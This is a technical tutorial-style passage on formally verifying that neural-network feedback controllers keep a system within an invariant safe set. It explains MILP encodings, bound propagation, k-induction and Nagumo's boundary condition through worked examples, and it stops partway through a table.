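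The 12 neurons allow 4,096 on/off combinations, but most cannot occur because the ten neurons in the hidden layer switch along ten lines in the plane, which divide it into at most 56 regions. Karg and Lucia also proved convergence by showing that every trajectory from the polygon enters a small region around the equilibrium within six steps. That proof needs six copies of the network in one MILP, and so six times as many binary variables.

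### Bounding the loop with linear functions

Bound propagation is faster than computing the exact maximum, but it gives only an upper bound. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity in turn. On [−4, 4], the running example's two neurons have outputs between 0 and 5 and between 0 and 3. The input u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) is then at most 1 − 0 + 3 = 4, and the next state is at most 4.8 + 4 + 0.1 = 8.9. Even with the network's exact range, [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives 4.8 + 1 + 0.1 = 5.9, so the check on this facet still fails because the bound exceeds 4. The sum combines the largest x with the largest u, but the network outputs u = 1 only when x is at most −1.

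Linear bounds keep track of how u depends on x. An undecided neuron, whose input a ranges from −p to q, satisfies

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ q(a + p)/(p + q)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, and the lower line passes through the origin. To bound u from above, the tool needs a lower line for the first neuron, which has a minus sign, and an upper line for the second:

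- With α = 1, ReLU(x + 1) ≥ x + 1.
- With p = 5 and q = 3, ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 3(x − 1 + 5)/8 = 0.375x + 1.5.

The next state, including the disturbance, is therefore at most

1.2x + 1 − (x + 1) + (0.375x + 1.5) + 0.1 = 0.575x + 1.6.

This linear bound is largest at x = 4, where it equals 3.9, so the facet passes. The true maximum is also 3.9.

The bound at x = 4 is 8.9 − 5α. With α = 0 it is no better than interval arithmetic, and the facet passes only if α is at least 0.98. For the facet on the other side, the second neuron's slope is the important one, and its best value is 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN can adjust such slopes by numerical optimization, hence the α in its name.

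For deeper networks, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a calculation that runs backwards from the output, which is a linear function of the last layer's neurons. The tool replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and substitutes the weights of the layer before. It repeats this until only the state x remains. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Each pass requires a range for each neuron's input, which the tool can get by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

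The procedure can also treat the plant and the facet directions as further layers. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* does this to bound the next state of the closed loop along any facet directions the user supplies. The bounds on h_i · F(x) then account for how the input depends on the state, which a separate analysis of the network would miss.

### Splitting the set

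When a bound is too loose, the tool can split the set into smaller boxes and bound the maximum on each. A facet passes once it passes on every box. This is called branch and bound, as is the similar search inside a MILP solver. Splitting tightens the bounds because the lines fit more closely over a smaller range, and because many neurons are always active or always inactive within a single box.

In the running example, one split at 0 is enough even with the worst slope, α = 0. On [0, 4], the first neuron is always active, and the bound on the next state becomes 0.95x + 0.1, which is at most 3.9. On [−4, 0], the bound is at most 1.1. Interval arithmetic needs seven successive halvings because, even after splitting, it doesn't account for the connection between x and u. On a box [4 − h, 4] with both neurons active, it returns an upper bound of 3.9 + h, so the box next to 4 can be at most 0.1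 wide.

α,β-CROWN either splits the longest side of a box or estimates which side's length most affects the bound, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. However, halving every side of a box with eight variables produces 256 smaller boxes, so splitting the state space becomes expensive in high dimensions. The alternative is to split on neurons, treating the active and inactive cases separately as a MILP solver does. The work then depends on the number of undecided neurons instead.

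Before computing any bounds, the verifier looks for a counterexample by starting from many states in the box and moving each one step by step towards a larger violation. If it finds a violation, it returns "falsified". If the bounds pass on every box, it returns "verified". If time runs out first, it returns "unknown", which is common when the true maximum lies very close to b_i, because the boxes near that point then have to be tiny. A run that only computes bounds can stop at any time, and the bounds obtained so far are valid.

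α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while many candidates have other shapes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* deals with this by placing the candidate S inside a box B and proving a statement about every state x in B: either x lies outside S, or the next state lies in S. The tutorial's main examples use sets of the form S = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ}. Here V is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falls at every step. The verifier proves that each x in B either has V(x) ≥ ρ or has a successor x⁺ with

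x⁺ ∈ B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. S is then invariant because V(x⁺) is also below ρ. The fall in V proves convergence too, so this condition is stricter than invariance alone requires.

### How long the check takes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, measured how long α,β-CROWN takes to prove this stricter condition. They trained each controller together with its function V and split the box B into smaller boxes during training to make the verifier's bounds tight. The verifier could later start from these smaller boxes or from all of B.

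| Problem | State variables | Time from the whole box | Time from the training boxes | Boxes examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 12 s | 2.2 s | 14,196 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 68 s | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off, moving in a plane | 6 | 109 s | 16 s | 41 million |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 144 s | 49 s | 154 million |
| The same quadrotor with an estimated state | 8 | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

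In these problems, the verifier examined far more boxes as the number of state variables rose. Training also affects verification time. An earlier method, which trained only on individual counterexamples, produced controllers for the two quadrotor problems that took 1.1 and 8.9 hours to verify, and their certified sets were much smaller. These times therefore do not show how long the check would take for a network trained without verification in mind.

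In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak checked invariance for a pendulum under disturbances of up to 10 per cent of the motor's maximum torque. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller adds two internal variables to the pendulum's two, so the closed loop has four. For different values of ρ, they checked both invariance and a second condition that limits the effect of the disturbance, to find the largest set {x : V(x) ≤ ρ} that passes.

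A looser analysis can certify a much smaller area. An older method replaces the sine and the torque limit by quadratic inequalities and then solves a convex optimization problem. For one controller and one function V, it certified an area of 0.16 in the plane of angle and angular speed, while α,β-CROWN certified 8.2, or 51 times as much. The older method took about two seconds and α,β-CROWN nine minutes. Retraining the controller and V increased the area certified by α,β-CROWN to 12.5. For the retrained V, a search for counterexamples found none up to an area of 13.1, so α,β-CROWN missed at most about 5 per cent of the area that the search could not rule out.

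In the same experiments, checks took up to 99 minutes when the actual torque could differ from the commanded one by 25 per cent. The method does not prove that the box around each candidate contains the whole candidate. Junnarkar and colleagues find the box by sampling states from the candidate and adding a small margin, so the verifier would never check any part of the candidate that extended beyond the box.

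Earlier work often used dReal, a solver for formulas with non-linear functions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) compares dReal with α,β-CROWN on continuous-time plants, where the conditions involve derivatives. On six problems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds each, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. But derivatives also make α,β-CROWN much slower in higher dimensions. It took 21 hours for a cart-pole and 58 hours to prove a single set invariant for a quadrotor with six variables.

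### Plants with sines and products

The MILP encoding is exact only if the plant, like the network, is piecewise linear, and many machines are not. For example, a drone's sideways acceleration depends on its thrust multiplied by the sine of its tilt angle. Bound propagation bounds such functions above and below with straight lines, as it does with the ReLU. Between 0 and π the sine curves downwards, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the reverse is true. If a range includes angles on both sides of zero, α,β-CROWN uses tangents for both bounds.

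For a product xy with x between x₁ and x₂ and y between y₁ and y₂, the bounds come from multiplying two terms that cannot be negative. For example, (x − x₁)(y − y₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁.

The other corners of the rectangle give one more lower bound and two upper bounds, and all four bounds together are called the McCormick envelope. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the lower bounds are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Both equal −1 at the centre, where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces this error to a quarter. The error of the straight line below a sine also falls to about a quarter when the range halves, so splitting helps with smooth plants too. But unlike a ReLU, a curved function never becomes exactly linear on a small box, so some error always remains.

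### Rounding errors in the check

A verifier rounds its results, and a tiny error can matter when a candidate has almost no margin. In the running example, the loop maps [−4.5, 4.5] exactly onto itself, because 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5. The interval [−4.500001, 4.500001] is not invariant, but its image extends beyond it by only 0.0000002, so a tool that tolerates violations of up to one millionth would accept it. If a state starts at the upper end of this interval, under the worst disturbance its distance from 4.5 grows by 20 per cent at each step, and after 76 steps the state is above 5.5.

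Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violate properties a verifier had supposedly proved, which showed that floating-point errors can lead to false results in practice. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between verifiers that are sound in theory and their implementations. A tool can close this gap in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

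The controller's arithmetic needs separate treatment because rounding can change the properties of the network itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. General software verifiers can analyse the network's code directly, but they do not scale to large networks. Small rounding errors are easier to handle by treating them as a disturbance, as Teuber and colleagues do, and including them in d_i. The candidate [−4, 4] has a margin of 0.1 at each end, which is far larger than the error 32-bit rounding could cause in a network with two neurons.

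## Why a safe set often fails the one-step check

A candidate set can fail the one-step check even if every trajectory that starts in it is safe. A failure has one of three causes:

1. Some trajectories leave the set and then reach an unsafe state or never return.
2. Some trajectories leave the set for a while, but all of them stay safe and return.
3. No trajectory leaves the set, but the bound on its image is too loose to prove this.

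If trajectories leave the set and never return, engineers have to change the set or the controller. If trajectories leave but later return, a different shape or a proof that covers several steps may be enough. If no trajectory leaves, engineers only need a tighter bound.

### A stable loop that leaves a box

The disturbance-free loop F(x) = 0.9Rx, where R rotates the plane by 45 degrees about the origin, brings the state 10 per cent closer to the origin at each step, so every trajectory converges. Yet the box [−1, 1]² fails the check because F moves its corner (1, 1) to (0, 0.9√2), or about (0, 1.27), which is outside the box. The image of the box is a square standing on one corner, and an upright box needs a half-width of about 1.27 to contain it.

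One step later, the trajectory is back in the box. Two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees and multiply its distance from the origin by 0.81, so they map the box exactly onto a box with half-width 0.81. A tool that encloses the first image in a box before computing the second step returns a half-width of 1.62 instead, because of the wrapping effect.

The box fails even though it lies inside an invariant set, the disc of radius √2 around the origin. A subset of an invariant set need not be invariant, because trajectories can leave the subset while staying in the larger set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a set inside the largest control-invariant set is not necessarily control-invariant. An engineer who draws a box well within the safe region therefore has no particular reason to expect it to be invariant.

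### Simulating from the state a solver returns

When a solver cannot prove that every successor state stays within a facet's limit, it often returns a state x* in S whose successor seems to violate that limit. If the loop has disturbances, the solver also returns the disturbance. Simulating the actual network and the plant model from x* narrows down the cause.

| Simulation from x* | What it proves | What remains open |
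|---|---|---|
| The next state lies in S | The bound is too loose at x* | Whether another state leaves S |
| The trajectory leaves S and reaches an unsafe state | No safe invariant set contains x* | Whether the loop can reach x* from X₀ |
| The trajectory leaves S and returns safely | S is not invariant | Whether all other trajectories return safely |
| The trajectory leaves S and is still outside when the simulation ends | S is not invariant | Whether it returns later or becomes unsafe |

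In the running example, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 5.9 on [−4, 4], but a simulated step from x = 4 reaches at most 3.9, so the bound is too loose. But the candidate [−5, 5] is not invariant. From x = 5 with w = 0.1, the next states are 5.1, 5.22 and 5.36, and they keep growing while the disturbance stays at 0.1.

A simulation starts from one state and follows one sequence of disturbances. Under different disturbances, a trajectory from the same state may not return, so even a thousand safe returns don't prove that every trajectory from every state returns.

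If the solver returns "unknown", there is neither a proof nor a state to simulate, and all three causes remain possible. Engineers can sample states from S and simulate from them, which may reveal a state from which the system leaves S but cannot prove that none exists. If an extensive search finds no such state and the upper bound exceeds the limit only slightly, a loose bound is the most likely explanation, and tightening it is a sensible first step.

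### More facets

For the rotating loop, a regular octagon passes the one-step check. Each step rotates the octagon by 45 degrees, which maps it onto itself, and then scales it by 0.9, so all eight facets pass with a margin of 10 per cent. The octagon's facets must be √2 from the origin for it to contain the box [−1, 1]².

The safe region may not have room for a set that large. A smaller octagon, whose corners are the four corners of the box and the four tips of its image, such as (1.27, 0), is also invariant. F maps the box's corners to these tips, and the tips to points inside the octagon, such as (0.81, 0.81). Every invariant set that contains the box must also contain the tips, because trajectories from the box pass through them. If states beyond 1.2 are unsafe, engineers have to leave the corners of the box out of the set. The largest regular octagon inside the box is invariant and covers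 83 per cent of the box's area.

Each extra facet requires another maximization, and loops that contract slowly need more facets. If a loop rotates by an unknown angle and multiplies distances by c, a regular polygon with N sides is certain to pass when cos(180°/N) ≥ c. This takes seven sides for c = 0.9 and 23 for c = 0.99. More state variables also require more facets. A template that bounds each of n variables and every sum and difference of two variables has 2n² facets, or 288 for 12 variables, so choosing the directions well is worthwhile.

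### Containment after several steps

Engineers can also keep the box and prove that trajectories return to it. If F^k(S) ⊆ S for some k, and none of the sets S, F(S), …, F^{k−1}(S) contains an unsafe state, then all trajectories from S are safe for unlimited time, as with a forward analysis that returns to X₀.

The box passes with k = 2 if its tilted image contains no unsafe states. This condition is needed because a trajectory can be unsafe after one step and still be back in the box after two. For example, if states with a first coordinate above 1.2 are unsafe, the trajectory from (1, −1) reaches (1.27, 0) after one step and returns to the box after the second.

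A larger k does not always help. The box passes for k = 2 but fails for k = 3, because its image after three steps fits only in a box with a half-width of at least 1.03. It passes again for k = 4 and above.

States may also return to the set after different numbers of steps. Lunardi and colleagues distinguish this case from a return after a fixed number of steps, for systems whose inputs have not yet been fixed by a controller. They call a set K-step control-invariant if suitable inputs can bring every state back after exactly K steps, and within-N-step control-invariant if suitable inputs can bring every state back within N steps, possibly at different times. Both definitions require the intermediate states to be admissible. The difference matters for predictive controllers because they replan at every step and may aim for a different state in the set each time, so the planned return may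 never happen. An earlier proof by the same group overlooked this, and the 2026 paper corrects it.

The weaker condition is enough to prove safety because a fixed network produces only one trajectory from each state, and each return to S starts another stretch of at most N safe steps. But it is harder to check, because the solver has to rule out any state whose next N successors all lie outside S. Each successor could violate any of the m facets, which gives up to m^N combinations, or 4,096 for an octagon and four steps.

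In continuous time, *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) calls a set "recurrent" if trajectories that start in it keep returning to it. Recurrence alone is too weak for a safety proof because, as *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points out, it does not limit how far a trajectory travels between visits. The paper therefore introduces τ-recurrence, which requires the time between visits to be at most τ. For closed and bounded sets, this also limits the distance.

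### Tools that bound several steps jointly

Checking containment after k steps helps only if the tool tracks how later states depend on the starting state. Otherwise, it computes a bound of 1.62 instead of 0.81 for the rotating loop. One way to track this dependence is to encode k linked copies of the plant and network in a single MILP, as Karg and Lucia did for six steps.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible for plants whose equations contain sines and products. Its tool, OvertPoly, lays a grid over the relevant states and computes lower and upper values for the plant's equations at each grid point. It divides the grid into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and interpolates between the grid points. The true function then lies between two surfaces made of flat pieces, which together form a polyhedral enclosure. For functions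 of one variable, the values come from chords and tangents. OvertPoly adds these values to enclose a sum and uses interval arithmetic or the tighter McCormick envelope to enclose a product. In the MILP, binary variables select the triangle that contains the state.

On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, OvertPoly bounded 20 linked steps in under three hours. OVERTVerify, an older MILP tool, took more than three hours for three steps. It was much more precise, though, with sets several orders of magnitude smaller in volume at 20 steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* later used polyhedral enclosures to compute backwards from a target set to the states that can lead to it.

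CLIPPER, from September 2026, builds on the same enclosures but avoids the MILP. It replaces each enclosure with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on a box, so bound propagation can handle the plant together with the network. By default, CLIPPER encloses the state in a new box after every step. If those boxes are too loose, it can instead carry bounds across the steps that are linear in the initial state and all disturbances. For the rotating loop, these bounds give the exact half-width of 0.81, because both steps are linear. CLIPPER can also split the set of states at any intermediate step. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set did.

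On the wheeled robot, OvertPoly took 66 minutes, about 50 times as long as CLIPPER. CLIPPER also accepts activation functions other than ReLU. It computed reach sets for an aircraft with 12 state variables in 15 seconds, a problem too large for either MILP tool.

Joint bounds helped much less with an emergency-braking controller that works from camera images. A generative network stands in for the camera, which makes the loop much larger. An earlier analysis had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of those needed only a short calculation of how much speed the car loses to drag alone. Step-by-step bounds settled 44 cells and joint bounds settled nine, and the three counts overlap.

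Akinwande and colleagues guarantee safety only up to the horizon T. In principle, CLIPPER could start from a candidate set S and test whether the set reached after k steps lies inside S. If it does, and the intermediate sets are safe, this would prove safety for unlimited time. Their published guarantees do not include this test.

### k-induction

Containment after several steps lets trajectories leave S in the meantime. This is no use if S is already the whole safe region. An alternative is k-induction, a method from program verification. Let P be the set that the loop must never leave. The proof has two parts:

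- **Base case:** every trajectory from X₀ lies in P at steps 0 to k − 1.
- **Inductive step:** whenever k consecutive states of the loop lie in P, the next state also lies in P. The sequence may start at any state in P, even one that the loop cannot reach from X₀.

The base case covers the first k states, and the inductive step adds one state at a time without end. With k = 1, these reduce to the conditions X₀ ⊆ P and F(P) ⊆ P.

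For the rotating loop and P = [−1, 1]², the inductive step holds with k = 2, because two steps map the whole box into itself. The base case holds if X₀ is, for example, [−0.78, 0.78]², whose image fits in the box, but fails if X₀ is the whole box. Without the base case, we would wrongly conclude that the trajectory from (1, 1) never leaves the box.

When k-induction succeeds, the states in P whose next k − 1 successors also lie in P form an ordinary invariant set. Here that set is an octagon, the box with its corners cut off where |x₁ + x₂| or |x₁ − x₂| exceeds 1.57. k-induction produces the diagonal facets without anyone having to choose them.

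The solver needs k copies of the network for the inductive step, and the step may fail for every k. In the running example, with X₀ = [3, 3.5] and P = [−5, 5], the loop is safe from X₀. But a trajectory that starts at 4.501 under the constant disturbance w = 0.1 stays in P for 34 steps and leaves at the 35th. Trajectories that start closer to 4.5 take even longer to leave, so for every k some sequence stays in P for k steps and then leaves. The loop never reaches these states from X₀, but the inductive step must cover them.

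### whiRL 2.0

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-induction to learned controllers for computer networks. Their earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, searched for violations within k steps of an initial state, so it could find faults but rarely prove there were none. Its successor, whiRL 2.0, alternates this search with k-induction and increases k until one of them succeeds or time runs out.

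One of the controllers, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 48 hidden neurons and receives three statistics for each of its last ten decisions. Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. For such properties, the solver checks that the desired action must occur within any k consecutive steps, starting from any state, so the proof needs no base case. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the one for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. The tool narrows the search by requiring consecutive inputs to agree on the part of the history they share.

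For Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, k = 1 was enough. In about 20 minutes, whiRL 2.0 proved that Pensieve does not favour the highest resolution when downloads are slow and little video is in reserve. The proof assumes download times between 4 and 15 seconds for each four-second piece of video.

A third controller, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to machines. The tool proved within seconds, without using k-induction, that DeepRM has a fault. When all jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if no machine is free.

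whiRL 2.0 also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user specifies an output and the relevant inputs, and the tool repeatedly halves the interval between a limit it can prove and one it can refute. Aurora should never lower its rate in excellent conditions, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. The search found a limit on how much it can do so in one step.

These results hold at every step where the stated conditions apply, but we can conclude little from them about a physical loop. The proofs for Aurora assume that network conditions stay excellent or poor instead of modelling how the sending rate affects them. The limit on Aurora's output comes from queries about a single decision, so it does not describe a set that the closed loop maps into itself. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and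 Tripakis (2023) also note that the search relies on special features of communication systems and checks a weaker condition than the one-step check.

### Using facts about reachable states

A separately proved fact can exclude the unreachable states that make a check fail. Suppose that a set R contains every state the loop can reach from X₀. If X₀ ⊆ S, it is then enough to prove

F(S ∩ R) ⊆ S.

Each state of a trajectory lies in R by assumption, so if it also lies in S, the next state lies in S.

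In the rotating loop, the distance from the origin never increases. If every initial state is in the box and at most 1.1 from the origin, every reachable state is also within 1.1 and its successor is within 0.99, so the box passes the check in one step. In the running example, the invariant set [−4, 4] contains X₀ and excludes the states near 4.5 that made k-induction fail.

Engineers must first find and prove such a fact. A linear fact adds only a few constraints to the MILP, but a disc requires a non-linear solver or an enclosing polygon. Engineers may prove S and R together by assuming that the current state lies in both, but the proof is circular if it assumes that the next state lies in S to prove that it lies in R, and also assumes that it lies in R to prove that it lies in S.

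### Splitting the candidate into pieces

Splitting the set, which tightens bound propagation, also helps when separate tools analyse the network and the plant. Zhou and Tripakis illustrate this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then restart. Its network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to restart. An analysis that records only the possible outputs for the whole set {0, 1, 2, 3} has to allow −1 at 3, so the counter appears to reach 4. Splitting the set into {0, 1, 2} and {3} leaves only one possible output for each piece, so the check succeeds.

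Their algorithm starts with the whole candidate set as one piece. A network verifier bounds the network's outputs on the piece, and Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, uses these bounds and the plant's equations to check where the successor states lie. If every successor lies in the candidate, the piece passes. If every successor lies outside, the candidate is not invariant and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm halves each side of the piece and repeats the check on the smaller boxes.

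Zhou and Tripakis tested this on networks that steer an object across a plane, with and without random variation in how far it moves. For a network with two layers of 56 neurons and no random variation, Z3 took 20 minutes when given the whole problem at once, while their algorithm took 0.4 seconds. With 64 or more neurons per layer, Z3 alone always took more than an hour. The algorithm never took more than 5.3 seconds, even with 1,024 neurons per layer, and split at most 102 boxes. But the problem has only two state variables, so splitting takes little computation.

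The algorithm may also run forever. In the running example, the candidate [−5, 5] is not invariant, because a state of 5 moves to 5.1 if w = 0.1. But it moves to 4.9 if w = −0.1. No matter how small the piece next to 5 becomes, it has successors both inside and outside the candidate, so the algorithm keeps splitting it. A MILP that treats w as a variable refutes this candidate immediately.

The algorithm always finished in the experiments. It proved that the candidate set was invariant for 17 of the 18 networks and refuted this for one, which had 128 neurons per layer. All 18 tests used the same box, and the safe region extends between 0.01 and 0.03 beyond it on each side. The refuted network may therefore still be safe, if the trajectories that leave the box stay within that margin.

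## Checking only the boundary in continuous time

The one-step check has to cover the whole set because a single step can take the state from deep inside the set to outside it. In continuous time, the state cannot jump, so it must cross the boundary to leave. Engineers therefore only need to know which way the state moves on the boundary.

A continuous version of the running example is

ẋ = 0.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

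where ẋ is the rate at which x changes and u comes from the same network as before. The candidate [−4, 4] has only two boundary points. At x = 4 the network outputs −1, so ẋ is at most 0.8 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.1 and x falls. At x = −4 it rises, by symmetry. No trajectory can leave, whatever the loop does between these two points.

### Nagumo's condition

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved the general rule in 1942. Let v(x) be the velocity of the closed loop at state x, meaning the list of rates at which the state variables change when the network supplies the input. A closed set S, which is one that includes its boundary, is invariant if and only if v(x) does not point out of S at any boundary point x. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, state this formally as

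lim inf dist(x + t·v(x), S) / t = 0 as t falls to 0,

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of S. If the state moved away from x in a straight line at velocity v(x), it could stray from S only by a distance that is negligible compared with t. The velocities that satisfy this at x form the tangent cone of S at x. Velocities that run along the boundary belong to it too.

The theorem requires v to be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, v changes by at most a constant times the change in the state. Without this, a trajectory can leave through a point where the velocity is zero. For example, if ẋ = 2√|x| and S is the set of all x ≤ 0, the velocity at the only boundary point, 0, is zero, so it does not point outwards. Yet x(t) = t² starts at 0, satisfies the equation and leaves S at once. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, so the condition holds for most plants they control.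 It fails for controllers like those of Bacci and colleagues, which switch abruptly between a few actions. If there are disturbances, the velocity must not point outwards for any permitted disturbance.

For a box, the condition concerns one state variable per face. On the face where x_i has its largest value, x_i must not be rising, and on the opposite face it must not be falling. For a polyhedron {x : Hx ≤ b}, each facet i must pass the test

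max { h_i · v(x) : x ∈ S and h_i · x = b_i } ≤ 0.

As in discrete time, each facet requires one maximization, but over only that facet instead of the whole set. If the maximum is positive, the trajectory from the point where it is attained leaves S immediately, so the candidate is not invariant. This argument fails if the controller holds its input constant between samples, because the velocity at the boundary then depends on an input the network computed for an earlier state.

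### Linear plants need only finitely many points

A facet still contains infinitely many states. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) reduces them to a finite list for plants of the form ẋ = Ax + Bu with a ReLU controller. A ReLU network divides the state space into polyhedral regions, and within each region its output is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The closed loop's velocity v(x) is then affine in each region too, so on the part of a facet that lies in one region, h_i · v(x) is affine and reaches its maximum at a corner of that part. If the velocity points inwards or along the boundary at all these corners, it does so on the entire facet.

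In two dimensions, the corners are those of S and the points where the border between two regions crosses the boundary of S. The test is exact, so a set that fails it is not invariant. It also works for a safe set with holes, such as a room with obstacles. At the edge of an obstacle the sign reverses, because the velocity must not point into the obstacle.

The algorithm finds the regions layer by layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a plane, which cuts the regions from the previous layer into smaller ones. If a region does not touch the boundary of the safe set, the algorithm can ignore it and all the smaller regions that later layers would cut it into.

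Jouret and colleagues timed this on a 2016 laptop. One example is a robot that moves in a square with two obstacles, where the network directly sets the robot's velocity. With two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the check took 28 seconds for 125 regions. With two layers of 256, it took 76 minutes for 1,835 regions. Depth mattered less than the total number of neurons, since eight layers of 32 took about as long as two layers of 128. The other example is a row of wagons connected by springs, with 16 hidden neurons in every test:

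| State variables | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 6 s |
| 4 | 253 | 62 s |
| 6 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

Jouret and colleagues report these times but not which controllers passed. No controller can pass with the candidate set printed for the wagons, because the set allows positions from 0 to 1 and speeds up to the value of the position, so a wagon at position 1 may still be moving outwards. The algorithm continues after a failure and checks every remaining corner, so the times still show how much computation the check takes.

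### Certifying a box with one evaluation

If the plant is non-linear, the largest outward velocity on a facet may occur between the corners. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore bound the velocity over each whole facet of a box. They use an inclusion function, which takes a box and returns lower and upper bounds on each component of the velocity inside it.

To build one, Harapanahalli and colleagues first bound the plant's partial derivatives over the box, which gives a matrix of intervals J_x for the state and another, J_u, for the input. A network verifier then supplies a matrix C and vectors d₁ and d₂ such that

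Cx + d₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + d₂

everywhere in the box. When they substitute these bounds for the input, the state is multiplied by J_x + J_u C. In the running example near zero, the plant contributes 0.2 and the network −1, which add up to −0.8 before any bounding takes place, so the bounds preserve the controller's stabilizing effect.

Let a_i and b_i be the lower and upper limits of the box for state variable i. The next step is to treat these limits as moving:

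- a_i changes at the lower bound on v_i over the face x_i = a_i;
- b_i changes at the upper bound on v_i over the face x_i = b_i.

With n state variables, this produces a system of 2n differential equations, called the embedding system. It has no disturbances, because the bounds already include the worst case. The box is invariant if no a_i is decreasing and no b_i is increasing. This is Nagumo's condition for a box, and checking it takes a single evaluation of the embedding system. If the bounds are exact, for example from a MILP, a box that fails this check is not invariant.

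### A nested family from one run

The embedding system can also produce more invariant boxes from the first one. This requires a monotone inclusion function, meaning its bounds never get looser when the box shrinks. With such a function, if two runs of the embedding system start with one box inside the other, the boxes stay nested.

Suppose the first box passes the sign condition. The box then shrinks or stays the same, so after a short time s it lies inside the first one. A run that starts from this later box is the same run shifted by s. The two runs stay nested, so the box at time t + s lies inside the box at time t for every t. The limits therefore never move outwards, so every box along the run passes the sign condition and is invariant.

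The boxes converge to a limiting box. Any trajectory that starts in the first box stays inside the moving one, so it converges to the limiting box too, even under disturbances. The method therefore proves convergence as well as safety. Engineers can also run the embedding system backwards to get larger invariant boxes, for as long as the sign condition holds.

In the running example, the upper limit b follows ḃ = 0.2b − 0.9 when b > 1 and ḃ = −0.8b + 0.1 when b < 1, and the lower limit mirrors it. Starting from [−4, 4], the interval shrinks towards [−0.125, 0.125]. Backwards in time, it grows towards [−4.5, 4.5]. At those endpoints, the disturbance and the plant's drift together cancel the controller's maximum output.

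Harapanahalli and colleagues applied the method to two vehicles moving in a plane, with eight state variables for their positions and velocities. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader towards the origin, and a conventional controller makes the follower chase the leader. The network learned from 5.7 million examples generated by a predictive controller that also avoids four round obstacles.

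A box aligned with the original axes was unsuitable here, so the set was a parallelotope, which is a box in the new coordinates y = Tx. The matrix T comes from the linearized closed loop at its equilibrium and is chosen so that each new coordinate shrinks roughly independently of the others. Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 took 40 seconds. The computer simulates the embedding system only approximately, but this need not weaken the proof, because each set can be checked against the sign condition separately.

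The first parallelotope keeps the leader's position within 0.06 of the equilibrium in each direction, while the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away. The proof therefore shows that the vehicles stay near their target once they are there, but it does not cover the journey past the obstacles.

### Polytopes by lifting

For many machines, no upright box is invariant under any controller. Suppose x₁ is a position and x₂ a velocity, and the controller sets the acceleration, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. At the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]², the position is at its limit and rising at a rate of 1. The controller can change the velocity only gradually, so the state leaves the box.

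*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024; published 2026) extends the method to polytopes (bounded polyhedra) with any number of facets. In the paper's example, the controller is u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, and a third pair of facets cuts off the problematic corners, so the candidate consists of all states for which x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The table lists three of the six facets, and the other three are their mirror images.

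| Facet | Other limits on the facet | Outward velocity | Exact maximum | Bound in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 | x₂ | 0 | 0 |
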